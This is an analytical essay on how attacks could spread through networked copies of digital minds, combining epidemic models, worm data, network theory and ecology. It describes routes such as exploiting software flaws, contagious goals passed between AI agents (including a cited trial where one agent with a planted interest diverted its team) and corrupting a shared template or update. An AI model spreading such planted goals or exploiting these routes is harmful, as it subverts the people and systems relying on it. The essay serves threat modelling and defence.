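# How fast attacks spread through networked copies of digital minds

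## The question and the terms it needs

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an emulation of a human brain or an advanced AI. Software is easy to duplicate, so a large population of digital minds might consist mostly of copies of a few originals, connected by a network. An attack that worked on one copy might well work on the rest. No such population exists yet, so it is hard to say how fast an attack would spread through one, but outbreaks among plants and computers show that epidemics can spread at very different speeds.

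In 1970 a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread through the maize fields of the United States. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, dates its rapid spread in Florida and other southeastern states from late February. Winds carried the spores north into Kentucky, Illinois and Indiana, and by late August, about six months later, the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. An estimated 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown that year shared a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which saved seed companies the cost of removing tassels by hand but turned out to make the plants susceptible. The Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that spread between computers without human help, infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

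Both outbreaks spread through nearly uniform populations, so uniformity cannot explain the difference between them. The fungus depended on wind and weather. Bauer lists a favourable environment, along with a susceptible host and a virulent pathogen, among the conditions that every plant disease needs. Drought in the western Corn Belt held the blight back in 1970, and cool, dry weather did so again the next summer. The epidemic lasted a single year, and the US lost about 16 percent of its corn crop (*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, 2024). Weather did not affect Slammer, whose growth slowed only once its own traffic had begun to fill the network.

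Distance and the patchy distribution of hosts slow natural epidemics without anyone planning it. The question is whether an attack on a network of copied minds would meet similar limits, or only those that somebody deliberately built. The available evidence comes from epidemiology, computer worms and experiments with today's AI agents, and all of it is either analogy or a partial test.

### Templates, copies and how they meet

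The *template* is the stored model or mind file from which running copies are made. For a brain emulation, it would be built from a scan. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg, who describes scanning a particular brain in detail and then building a software model so faithful that, when it runs, it has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original. Philosophers disagree about whether the result would be conscious, but the answer doesn't affect how an attack spreads. The closest thing to a template today is a language model's file of numerical weights.

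A *copy* is one running instance of a template, with its own inputs and memory. For example, two AI agents are two copies if they run on the same language model while one answers a customer's letters and the other repairs a program. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition, whereas human reproduction takes nine months to produce a baby. Fast replacement can help a defender if an attack has changed only a copy's memory, because the operator can delete that copy and start a clean one. But if the attack has changed the template, every new copy will contain the change.

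Epidemiologists have two standard models of how members of a population meet. In one, the *well-mixed population*, any member is equally likely to meet any other. The simplest epidemic model, which sorts people into susceptible, infectious and recovered, makes this assumption. In Huang and Morris's (2025) version, published in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, new infections appear at the rate βSI/N, where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, N is the whole population and β measures how often contact leads to infection. The Slammer worm nearly fit this assumption because it sent itself to random internet addresses, so nearby machines were no more likely to be targets than distant ones.

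A *metapopulation* is a set of local populations, or patches, with occasional movement between them. In towns linked by commuters, for example, people mix evenly inside each town, and an infection reaches another town only when somebody carries it there. Huang and Morris write a separate set of equations for each patch and add terms for the rate of movement between patches. If that rate is zero, an outbreak stays in the patch where it started. Whether a population of copies would be well-mixed or patchy depends on which copies can send messages to which others, and whoever sets up the network decides that.

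The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected member causes. If each infected agent passes an attack to two others, R is 2. An outbreak can grow only while R is above 1. In the simple model, R starts at R₀ = β/γ, where γ is the rate at which the infected recover. Its current value is R₀ × S/N, so R falls as the number of susceptible members, S, falls. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between the memories of AI agents, reports that R dropped below 1 as the number of uninfected agents shrank.

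R depends on the system an attack spreads through as well as on the attack itself. In *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn against treating the number as fixed even for ordinary diseases, because it depends on how people behave as well as on the germ. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents and treats R₀ as something to estimate separately for each deployment. A message that spreads freely among agents with shared files and open channels may die out among the same agents under stricter rules.

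R also doesn't measure speed, so an account of speed needs the *doubling time*, the time in which the number infected doubles during early growth. It was 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red, a 2001 worm. In the simple model the early doubling time is ln 2 / (γ(R₀ − 1)). If two infections both have an R₀ of 2, one whose victims stay infectious for a day on average doubles about every 17 hours, while one whose victims stay infectious for a minute doubles about every 42 seconds. A defence can therefore change one quantity without changing the other. A rule that delays every message by an hour lengthens the doubling time but doesn't change R, provided the messages still arrive. Cutting the number of contacts lowers R and may stop the outbreak.

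### Three routes to many copies

"Attack" covers several quite different events, and an argument about one of them may not carry over to the others.

An attacker can exploit a flaw in the software or machines that run the minds. The Slammer worm worked this way, through a programming error in a Microsoft database product. Such an intrusion would give unusually complete control over a digital mind. An emulation's mental states, in Sandberg's words as Chomanski quotes them, "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system", and an intruder could also copy the mind without its knowledge. The victim does not have to read or believe anything, so good judgement does not protect it. The attack can spread as fast as the machines and the network allow. It stops at machines that lack the flaw, that the attacker cannot reach, or whose operators have repaired them. However, releasing a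 patch does not ensure that operators install it. Microsoft had released one for Slammer's flaw before the flaw became public, and the worm still infected at least 75,000 machines.

The second route is through the messages that copies send each other. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas or goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. In one trial, a single agent with a planted enthusiasm for whales drew the other members of a programming team into a project on whale acoustics. Each step needs a recipient that reads the message, adopts the idea and has someone else to write to. The idea spreads at the pace of conversation, which need not be slow between digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think that minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware. Resistance limits this route,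 since some recipients ignore the message and others adopt the idea but fail to persuade anyone else.

An attacker can also tamper with the template, or with an update that every copy installs. In this common-source attack, the victims need not infect one another, so R does not describe the attack's spread. The attack travels as fast as the operator distributes new versions. If operators replace old copies with the newest edition as readily as Shulman and Bostrom expect, they would distribute a corrupted edition just as readily. The attack can be stopped or slowed only before it reaches the copies, by limiting who can alter the template, checking it before release, or staggering the release. Copies of a different template are unaffected unless they depend on the same update.

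Real attacks may combine these routes. The central hypothesis of *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* is that a shared resource can expose otherwise independent agents to one agent's rare misbehaviour, which susceptible recipients then amplify. A file that many agents read would first act as a common source and then start a contagion. The routes are still worth distinguishing because a defence against one can be useless against another. Splitting copies into groups that cannot exchange messages would keep a persuasive idea from spreading between groups, but it would not stop a bad update that all the groups install.

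### Where the worry comes from

Concern about the security of digital minds is older than today's AI agents. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger of brain emulation is strongly tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can in practice keep control of their processors' time, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. This makes sense because anyone who steals processors that can run minds gains the means to run a workforce.

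Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness depends on the same balance. If defenders can keep computers secure, publishing the technology openly would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness might make it more dangerous. They lean tentatively towards the first possibility. They also think emulation would be safer if it came early, while processors were still slow and its effects would be more gradual. Their argument doesn't settle how fast attacks would spread, but speed affects the balance. A defender who could repair any machine within a day would be well placed to stop an attack that needs a month to spread, but would have no hope of stopping one that needs ten minutes.

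In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) focus more on the stakes. They argue that once digital minds make up most of the population and do most of the work, cybersecurity is "paramount", because a breach could mean mass murder or the mass alteration of minds. Attackers would also have an incentive that an army massacring humans lacks. The massacre destroys production the army might have wanted to seize, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces digital minds and leaves the hardware intact takes over their production. If attacks also became harder to trace, they add, the world would be even less stable. They also mention attacks that strike many victims through shared vulnerabilities, and the chance to rehearse an attack on one exact copy before using it on the whole "copy clan".

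Bostrom and Shulman put these propositions forward very tentatively, and the propositions depend on a society that is already mostly digital. If accepted, they establish that somebody would have a strong motive to attack and that success would be terrible, but not that an attack would spread quickly, or from copy to copy at all.

There are reasons to doubt that it would. Networks have finite capacity, and an attack may use it up. Contacts also don't become random just because distance stops mattering. *A Continuous Markov-Chain Model for the Simulation of COVID-19 Epidemic Dynamics* observes that people in even the largest populations meet family, friends and coworkers more than strangers, and that geography is only one of many influences on whom they meet. Copies would have owners and jobs too, and one that keeps a hospital's records would have little reason to write to one that designs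 bridges. Chomanski argues that a competitive framework with many centres would protect emulations better than a centralised one. The argument concerns the abuse of vulnerable minds, but if such a framework also left the minds on many separate systems, the population would be patchy even though nobody had planned that as a defence against contagion.

Copies may also be isolated from one another by default. A chatbot that exchanges messages only with its user cannot pass a contagious idea directly to other copies. Even among agents that talk to one another, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that spread was fragile. Most of their mind viruses failed at the second step when the first infected agent could write to only one other, which then had to pass the idea on. A brief warning in an agent's instructions also made it almost immune. They call the risk real but currently limited.

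That is good evidence about small groups of present-day agents, since the programming team had six members, but weaker evidence about millions of copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect larger and more capable systems to give virulent strains more opportunity to evolve, and they note that agents already delegate work to one another and meet in shared chats and marketplaces. If copies are isolated only because nobody has yet had a reason to connect them, that isolation will end once somebody has a reason.

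## How contact patterns set the speed of an epidemic

The doubling time describes only the start of an outbreak. The time an infection takes to reach everybody also depends on who meets whom. In a well-mixed population, that time barely increases with population size. An infection that can pass only between neighbours takes far longer, and the gap widens as the population grows.

### Growth in a well-mixed population

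Suppose that nobody recovers, and that each infected member makes r contacts per unit of time that would pass on the infection if the other party were still susceptible. Once I of the N members have the infection, a random contact is susceptible with a probability of about 1 − I/N. The number infected therefore grows at the rate

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N).

This is logistic growth. While I is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is exponential, I = I₀e^(rt). Setting e^(rt) equal to 2 gives the early doubling time, ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. The formula in the previous section is the same one with recovery included, which makes r equal to γ(R₀ − 1). Later in the outbreak, a growing share of infected members' contacts are with others who already have the infection, so those contacts cause no new infections. That share reaches half when half the population is infected.

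If the outbreak starts with one member, the full solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−rt)).

Half the population is infected when (N − 1)e^(−rt) equals 1, which happens at t = ln(N − 1)/r, or log₂(N − 1) doubling times. With a doubling time of one day, an outbreak reaches half of a million people in about 20 days and half of a billion in about 30. Getting from 50 to 99 percent takes another 6.6 doubling times, whatever the size of the population. The time to near-saturation therefore grows only with the logarithm of N, so size alone gives a well-mixed population very little protection.

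### Why distance slows an epidemic

If hosts are spread over a plane and the infection passes only over short distances, hosts in the middle of the outbreak soon have only infected neighbours, so only hosts near the edge can still spread the infection.

In 1937 Ronald Fisher and Andrey Kolmogorov's group each described this kind of spread by adding random movement to logistic growth. Along a line, with u as the infected share of hosts at position x, the equation is

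∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + ru(1 − u).

The last term is the logistic growth from before, now at a single place. The term with D, the diffusion coefficient, represents movement, which carries the infection from places with more of it to places with less. On a plane, D equals a quarter of the mean squared distance the infection moves per unit of time, so an infection that moves 2 kilometres in a random direction each day has a D of 1 square kilometre per day.

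The result is a front that advances at the constant speed

c = 2√(rD).

The formula comes from the thinly infected zone ahead of the front, where u is so small that the bracket is close to 1. If u falls off there as e^(−k(x − ct)), the equation gives c = Dk + r/k. This sum is smallest when k = √(r/D), where it equals 2√(rD), and an outbreak that starts in one place settles down to this minimum speed. The front needs both movement and growth, because without movement the infection stays where it began and without growth it thins out. Because of the square root, an infection that grows four times as fast advances only twice as fast. In a well-mixed population, the same change would cut the time to saturation to a quarter.

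A front moving at constant speed c covers a disc of area πc²t² after time t, so the number infected grows with the square of time. The doubling time therefore lengthens as the outbreak spreads. An outbreak doubles its area in about 4 more days after spreading for 10 days, but takes another 41 after spreading for 100. The time to reach N evenly spaced hosts is proportional to the square root of N, whereas in a well-mixed outbreak it grows only with the logarithm of N.

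An infection can spread much more slowly when each host can infect only its neighbours. Suppose a million hosts form a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, one host at the centre is infected, and every infected host infects its four nearest neighbours at each step. After t steps, the infection fills a diamond of 2t² + 2t + 1 hosts. After 20 steps, 841 hosts are infected, whereas an infection that doubled at each step would have reached about a million. The diamond covers half the grid at about step 500, when its points touch the edges, and the infection needs another 500 steps to fill the corners.

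| Hosts | Well mixed: doublings to reach half | Grid: steps to reach half | Grid: steps to reach the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 15,800 | 31,600 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Steps and doublings are different units, but the comparison if anything favours the grid, because a host there can infect four others in a single step. If a step and a doubling each took one minute, an attack would reach half of a well-mixed population of a billion hosts in half an hour. On the grid, it would take 11 days to reach half the hosts and 22 days to reach the corners.

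### How a few long jumps remove the delay

Distance can stop protecting a population even if the population isn't well mixed. Suppose travellers carry the infection to 100 evenly spaced points on the million-host grid at the start. Each outbreak then has to fill only a 100 by 100 square, which takes about 100 steps instead of the 1,000 needed for the whole grid. With 10,000 starting points, the infection would cover the grid in about 10 steps.

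Watts and Strogatz (1998), in *Collective dynamics of ‘small-world’ networks*, studied how many long links it takes to shorten the paths between hosts. They arranged n hosts in a ring, linked each to its k nearest neighbours, and then, with probability p, moved one end of each link to a random host. When p is zero, the average path between two hosts has about n/(2k) links, which is 50 for a ring of 1,000 hosts with ten links each. In a completely random network of the same size, it has about ln n / ln k links, which is 3. Most of that drop happens while p is still very small, because a single shortcut shortens the paths between the two hosts it links, between their neighbours, and between their neighbours' neighbours.

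They then simulated a simple disease in these networks, with each infected host staying infectious for one unit of time. When the disease was infectious enough to reach everyone, the time it took fell much as the average chain length did. A less infectious disease could also now reach half the population. Yet two neighbours of the same host were still about as likely as before to be neighbours of each other. Someone inspecting a population of copies one group at a time could therefore find nearly all the messages staying local, and miss the few links that would make an outbreak fast.

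In this network a shortcut is as likely to cross the whole ring as to cross a small part of it. But seeds, spores and travellers make short trips more often than long ones, so the speed of spread depends on how quickly trips become rarer with distance. Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, worked this out for a beneficial mutation spreading through a population and applied the same reasoning to epidemics. In their model, the chance of a jump to a particular place at distance r on a plane falls as 1/r^(2+μ), so long jumps are rarer when μ is larger.

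If μ is above 3, the infected region grows at a steady speed, much as in the Fisher–Kolmogorov equation. If μ is between 2 and 3, the spread accelerates, and the radius grows as t^(1/(μ−2)). At μ = 2.5, the radius grows as t² and the area as t⁴. If μ is below 2, the radius eventually grows faster than any power of time but more slowly than an exponential. It follows exp(Bt^η), where B is a constant and η = log₂(4/(2+μ)). At μ = 1, η is about 0.42. As μ approaches zero, η approaches 1, and the growth becomes exponential, as in a well-mixed population.

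The acceleration comes from satellite outbreaks. A jump starts a new outbreak far ahead of the main one, and the new outbreak grows, sends out its own jumps and eventually merges with the rest. If a distant place is infected at time T, the decisive jump typically happens around T/2, so the main outbreak has about T/2 to grow before the jump, and the satellite has about T/2 to grow afterward until it reaches that place. The larger these two regions are, the more pairs of places a jump could connect early enough, so jumps can be rarer and still matter.

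Earlier equations wrongly predicted exponential growth for every distribution of this type, even those with very rare long jumps. Hallatschek and Fisher explain that the equations treat the infection as a continuous quantity, so a minute fraction of an infected individual arrives everywhere at once and starts to multiply, whereas a real individual either makes the jump or doesn't. Between μ = 2 and μ = 3, the spread still accelerates even though the diffusion coefficient D is finite. The formula 2√(rD) fails in this range because rare jumps add little to D but eventually dominate the epidemic. The local growth rate also has little influence on the later spread here, so slowing each local outbreak delays the acceleration but does not prevent it.

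These results describe only long-term behaviour, which an outbreak may never reach in practice. Hallatschek and Fisher calculate that with μ = 1.8, an outbreak would cover the Earth long before it settled into its final pattern. The results also depend on hosts staying infectious. If hosts recover quickly, those in the middle of the outbreak can no longer send out jumps, and the outbreak again spreads as a steady wave for every μ above 2.

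A long jump also speeds up an epidemic only if a lone arrival can start an outbreak. *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015) reports that long-distance dispersal doesn't accelerate the spread of species that die out at low density, because individuals that travel too far ahead fail to establish. Some contagions have a similar requirement. *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) finds that when members adopt something only after a large enough share of their contacts has, the pattern of spread depends strongly on that threshold. A copy that accepted an idea only after hearing it from several others would be hard to persuade through one long link, whereas an exploit that works on first contact would need only that link.

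### When traffic replaces distance

Aircraft can carry an infection a long way, but flights follow particular routes, so the distance between two cities is a poor guide to the traffic between them. *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) modelled a network of 4,069 airports with 25,453 direct connections and about 8.9 million passengers a day. Each airport was one patch of a metapopulation, and people moved between patches in proportion to air traffic. A simulated pandemic that began in Hong Kong showed no visible front on an ordinary map. Geographic distance explained only 34 percent of the variation in arrival times across airports.

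Brockmann and Helbing replaced kilometres with what they call effective distance. If a fraction P of the passengers leaving one airport fly to another, the effective distance of that leg is

d = 1 − log P.

With natural logarithms, a destination that receives a tenth of the passengers is 3.3 units away, and one that receives a thousandth is 7.9 units away. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of successive legs multiply, while distances should add. The 1 adds a fixed amount for each leg. The distance between any two airports is the length of the shortest path between them, which need not be the direct flight. Two legs that each take half the passengers total 3.4 units, which is shorter than the 4.0 units of a direct flight that takes 5 percent of them. The distance can also differ by direction. A small airport may send most of its passengers to a hub that sends very few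 of its own back, so an infection moves more easily from the small airport to the hub than in the other direction.

When distance was measured this way, the confusing pattern on the map became a circular wave moving at constant speed, and effective distance accounted for 97 percent of the variation in arrival times. Arrival time is roughly the effective distance divided by an effective speed. The distance depends only on how traffic is divided among the routes, while the speed depends on the disease and the overall amount of travel. Health authorities could therefore estimate the order in which places will be hit before they know how infectious a new disease is. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) later extended the measure to include many possible paths instead of just the shortest.

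A network of copies could have effective distances too, if some pairs exchanged far more messages than others. But because effective distance depends on the logarithm of a route's share of traffic, large cuts in traffic delay the spread less than one might hope. Reducing a route's share from a tenth to a thousandth adds only 4.6 units. The delay is limited because infections grow exponentially at the source. If travel falls to a hundredth of its former level, the first infected traveller will typically leave when there are a hundred times as many infected people, which takes 6.6 more doublings. That is about a month for an influenza that doubles every five days, and less than a minute for an attack that doubles every 8.5 seconds, as Slammer did.

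### Hubs, thresholds and immunity

Contact patterns also affect whether an infection can persist at all. A common model for studying this on networks lets infected hosts recover and immediately become susceptible again. Let λ be the rate at which the infection crosses a link, divided by the rate of recovery. If every host has k links, the infection dies out when λ is below about 1/k. When some hosts have more links than others, the threshold becomes

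λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. The square gives extra weight to hubs, which have more links through which to catch the infection and more through which to pass it on. Suppose that 999 hosts in every 1,000 have five links and the remaining one has 1,000. The average is about six links, but the threshold is only about 0.006. It would be 0.17 if every host had six.

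Scale-free networks are an extreme case. In these, the share of hosts with k links falls as a power of k, often with an exponent between 2 and 3, so a few hosts have a very large number of links. As such a network grows, its largest hubs gain links, ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit and the threshold falls towards zero. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) simulated networks of up to 8.5 million hosts and found no threshold. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* (Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani) later showed that the threshold vanishes whether hubs link mainly to other hubs or to hosts with few links.

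However, an infection that can persist may still be rare. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that when λ is small, the infected share is about 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where m is half the average number of links. With an average of six links and a λ of 0.05, about 0.25% of hosts are infected. Such a weak infection would disappear if every host had exactly six links. The researchers think this explains why computer viruses of the late 1990s survived for months at low levels, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report.

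The threshold also disappears only in infinitely large networks. A review, *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, credits Robert May and Alun Lloyd with first showing that a finite scale-free network keeps a positive threshold, though it may be very low. Limiting the number of links per host restores the usual threshold. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the usual threshold wherever hosts with very many links are exponentially rare. Capping how many others each copy can contact could therefore matter more than reducing the average number of contacts.

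Immunity lowers the reproduction number directly. If a fraction v of a well-mixed population is immune, R starts at R₀(1 − v). It is below 1, and the outbreak cannot grow, once

v > 1 − 1/R₀.

To prevent an epidemic, half the population must be immune if R₀ is 2, two thirds if it is 3, and nine tenths if it is 10. A smaller immune fraction v still slows the outbreak by reducing the early growth rate to γ(R₀(1 − v) − 1). With an R₀ of 3, immunising half the population makes the doubling time four times as long.

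The formula can mislead where hubs dominate. Immunising random hosts in a very large scale-free network reduces λ in proportion to the share immunised, but because the threshold is near zero, almost every host would have to be immune. Immunising the hubs works much better. In the example above, immunising the one host in 1,000 that has 1,000 links would leave no susceptible host with more than five links and raise the threshold from 0.006 to at least 0.2.

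Among copies of one template, the immune fraction, v, would probably start close to zero. Vaccination campaigns raise v one person at a time, but an operator could raise it almost to 1 by repairing the template and replacing the running copies.

### Measured speeds in nature

The Black Death is the standard example of an epidemic that advanced as a wave. *The small-world effect is a modern phenomenon* (Marvel, Martin and colleagues, 2013) reports that it spread north across Europe from 1347, reached France and Austria in 1348 and Germany in 1349, and arrived in Scandinavia and Russia in 1350. Its front moved at a fairly constant 800 kilometres a year, or about 2.2 kilometres a day. The Fisher–Kolmogorov formula can reproduce that speed with plausible numbers. If cases doubled every week, the diffusion coefficient D would have to be about 12 square kilometres a day, which corresponds to a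 typical movement of 7 kilometres a day, within walking distance. This is a fit and not a prediction, because nobody at the time measured the doubling time or how far people moved.

Marvel and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, inferring the pattern of contacts from the wave it produced. On a simulated grid of 1,000 by 1,000, they compared two diseases with the same average probability of transmission. A clear circular front formed when transmission fell off exponentially with distance, but satellite outbreaks appeared all over the grid when it fell off as a power of distance. They prove that, in their equation, a steady wave is possible only if contacts become exponentially rare with distance, and conclude that medieval Europe was not a small world in Watts and Strogatz's sense.

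The conclusion may be right, but the proof relies on the kind of continuous equation that Hallatschek and Fisher found unreliable for rare long jumps. Discrete, random jumps can also produce a steady wave when their lengths follow a power law, provided μ is above 3, or above 2 if people are infectious only briefly, as with plague, whose victims died or recovered within days. The wave is therefore good evidence that long-distance contacts were rare, but it doesn't establish that they were exponentially rare.

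The Black Death spread in many jumps that the smooth front on the map doesn't show. Plague broke out in Florence in early March 1348 and reached Modena, about 160 kilometres away, before it reached Siena, only 70 kilometres away. A SuperSummary study guide to Ole Benedictow's history of the Black Death gives average speeds of 40 kilometres a day by ship and about 2 overland. Ships carried the disease to ports, and it spread inland from there.

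Local spread, as well as transport, limited the speed of the Black Death. History Today's *The Black Death* explains that plague first had to spread among the local rats, and that on average 23 days passed between its arrival in a community and the first human death. A ship moving at 40 kilometres a day would cover about 900 kilometres in that time. Faster transport also doesn't guarantee a faster epidemic. *Recent results on the spatiotemporal modelling and comparative analysis* (2007) finds that the Black Death moved much faster on average than later bubonic plague in India, although India had railways that could carry infected rats, fleas and people across the subcontinent.

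In 1970 southern corn leaf blight spread roughly 2,000 kilometres from Florida to Minnesota at an average of about 11 kilometres a day, five times the overland speed of the Black Death. This speed is normal for a wind-borne crop disease. For example, blue mould moved north at 11 to 19 kilometres a day in four epidemics between 1979 and 1997.

Plant scientists expect such epidemics to accelerate. *Focus expansion and stability of the spread parameter estimate* combines logistic growth in time, at rate r, with a power law for the decline of disease with distance, whose exponent is b. Dividing the rate of change in time by the rate of change with distance gives a front speed of rs/b at distance s from the source. The front therefore moves twice as fast when it has travelled twice as far, so its distance from the source grows exponentially. This equation is also continuous, but the approximation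 may be better for a fungus than for human travellers, because a field releases so many spores that some land very far away.

The timing of the 1970 epidemic loosely fits that expectation. The blight took until June to spread through the southeastern states, then crossed most of the Corn Belt over the summer. But northern farmers plant later, and the fungus could not infect fields before corn was growing in them, so the growing season alone might explain the timing. The epidemic is a better test of the immune fraction. The 10 to 15 percent of the corn that was resistant, even if evenly mixed with the rest, could have stopped only a disease with an R₀ below about 1.2. Bauer reports that in 1971 growers outside the deep South planted 5 to 20 percent more resistant seed than expected, but the weather did more to hold the blight back.

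Speed in kilometres per day means very little for a pandemic carried by aircraft. Brockmann and Helbing looked at when 140 countries confirmed their first case of the H1N1 influenza that broke out in Mexico in March 2009. Geographic distance from Mexico accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in arrival times. Arrival times rose clearly and linearly with effective distance, though with more scatter than in the simulation, as expected when the date of a first confirmed case depends partly on who is testing. The 2003 SARS epidemic followed the same pattern in 29 countries.

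They also used the method to find where each outbreak began. An outbreak should look like a circular wave only from its true origin, so they tested each country as the possible source. The best match was Mexico for H1N1 and China for SARS. This is stronger evidence than the straight line alone, because a measure that only separated well-connected countries from isolated ones would have had trouble identifying the right origin.

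The simulated pandemic spread outwards at an average of 331 kilometres a day, about 150 times the overland speed of the Black Death. At that speed, it would reach the far side of the world, 20,000 kilometres away, about two months after reaching the source's neighbours. The simulated disease had an R₀ of 1.5 and an average infectious period of three and a half days, which gives a doubling time of nearly five days. Growing from one case to seven billion takes 33 doublings, or more than five months at that pace. Aircraft had thus made distance a smaller obstacle than the time people take to infect one another, whereas computers can infect one another within seconds.

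## How patchy populations keep diversity, and when isolation weakens them

Patchiness delays epidemics. It can also keep hosts and pathogens alive together for long periods when one or both would die out in a well-mixed population, and it can preserve several varieties of each. A varied population is harder to wipe out with a single attack. Dividing a population of copied minds into groups would not provide this protection by itself, because patches only preserve variety that comes from somewhere else. In nature, the most isolated hosts are also sometimes the most vulnerable.

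### How patches keep enemies alive together

A pathogen that kills most of the hosts it reaches will spread through a well-mixed population until few hosts are left, then die out for lack of new ones. If the same hosts live in many patches with little movement between them, the pathogen still dies out within each patch, but it reaches the patches at different times. While one patch is losing its hosts, another is recovering and a third hasn't yet been infected. Hosts from the healthy patches resettle the empty ones, and the pathogen eventually follows. Every patch can lose its hosts repeatedly while both species survive in the region.

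The ecologist Richard Levins described the resettlement part of this process in 1969. If p is the share of patches that have hosts, m the rate at which hosts from an occupied patch settle new ones when the rest are empty, and μ the rate at which local populations die out, then

dp/dt = mp(1 − p) − μp.

The share of occupied patches settles at 1 − μ/m, where m is the rate at which hosts resettle patches and μ is the rate at which they die out in them. Hosts that resettle twice as fast as they die out will occupy half the patches. If they resettle more slowly than they die out, they will disappear.

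Whether the patches empty at the same time matters just as much. Suppose that each of 50 patches is empty 90 percent of the time. If the patches empty and refill independently, the chance that all 50 are empty at a given moment is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. With 100 patches it is about 1 in 38,000. If outbreaks in all the patches rise and fall together, the chance is 9 in 10, however many patches there are. Some movement between patches is needed to refill empty ones, but too much synchronizes the outbreaks.

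Huffaker (1958), in *Experimental studies on predation*, produced such a system on laboratory trays, using a mite that feeds on oranges and a second mite that preys on the first. He covered most of each orange, leaving small patches of food exposed, and in some arrangements he scattered the oranges among rubber balls. In nearly every arrangement, the two populations peaked once, then the predators ate all or nearly all the prey and starved.

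The arrangement that worked had 120 oranges, each with a twentieth of its surface exposed. Barriers of petroleum jelly slowed the predators, which could only walk. The prey could climb small wooden posts and drift away on silk threads in the breeze from a fan. Predators and prey went through three cycles of growth and decline, and Huffaker thought the cycles could have continued. No orange stayed safe, but the prey survived because they reached new oranges before the predators did.

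In a larger experiment, Huffaker, Shea and Herman (1963) spread the food over three wire shelves in a cabinet. The two species lasted for 490 days, until a disease ended the experiment. When the team tripled the food and changed nothing else, the system collapsed during the first crash in prey numbers, because the extra food had supported enough predators to search the whole area. The patchy layout protected the prey only while the predators were too few or too slow to cover all the patches at once.

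These experiments kept two species alive, but they didn't test whether patches also preserve varieties within a species. *Evolution of Pathogen Specialisation in a Host Metapopulation* (Papaïx, Burdon and colleagues, 2014) simulated 50 patches containing two varieties of plant and a fungus with airborne spores. Conditions are the same in every patch. The fungus starts as a single generalist type, whose spores each have a 0.2 probability of infecting a plant they land on, whichever variety it is. A few spores in a thousand mutate into slightly different types, which are better at infecting one variety and worse at infecting the other. The most extreme specialists infect one variety with a probability of 0.4 and can't infect the other.

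In simulations of 20,000 time steps, up to four groups of fungus survived together when seeds and spores both travelled only very short distances. Two were full specialists and two were partial specialists. That is more than the single generalist or two specialists one might expect with only two kinds of host. More groups could survive because the patches were out of step. At any moment, each plant variety was common in some patches and rare in others, so each group of fungus was doing well somewhere.

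When seeds or spores travelled far, populations in different patches rose and fell together. One plant variety became common everywhere, its specialist fungus multiplied, and the variety crashed everywhere. Eventually a crash eliminated one variety, and only the fungus that specialised in the other remained. This outcome depends partly on the assumption that specialists gain more on one variety than they lose on the other. When Papaïx and colleagues made the gain and loss equal, at most three groups survived together, and wide dispersal left a single generalist fungus without eliminating either plant variety.

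Viruses that infect bacteria can coexist in a similar way. In the model from *Stochastic microbial dispersal drives local extinction and global diversity*, the stronger of two viruses always displaces the weaker one within a single patch, but both can persist across a set of connected patches.

### How local spread can favour restraint

Patchiness also affects which pathogens succeed. Biologists call the harm a pathogen does to its host *virulence*, and many models measure it as the extra risk of death. These models usually assume that a more virulent pathogen also infects new hosts at a higher rate. In a well-mixed population, such a pathogen keeps reaching new hosts until they run short across the whole population. If it can infect only its neighbours, it soon surrounds itself with hosts that are dead or already infected. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments,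 uses the term "self-shading" for this effect. A milder strain leaves more living hosts nearby, so it may still be spreading after the virulent strain has run out of hosts.

Wild, Gardner and West (2009) separate two reasons why limited dispersal favours slower growth. Offspring that stay near home are worth less to a parasite than offspring that leave, because those that leave may reach patches with few or no parasites. Offspring that stay also compete for hosts with their parent and its relatives. Restraint can therefore evolve because it helps a parasite and its kin leave more descendants, even if it doesn't benefit the species.

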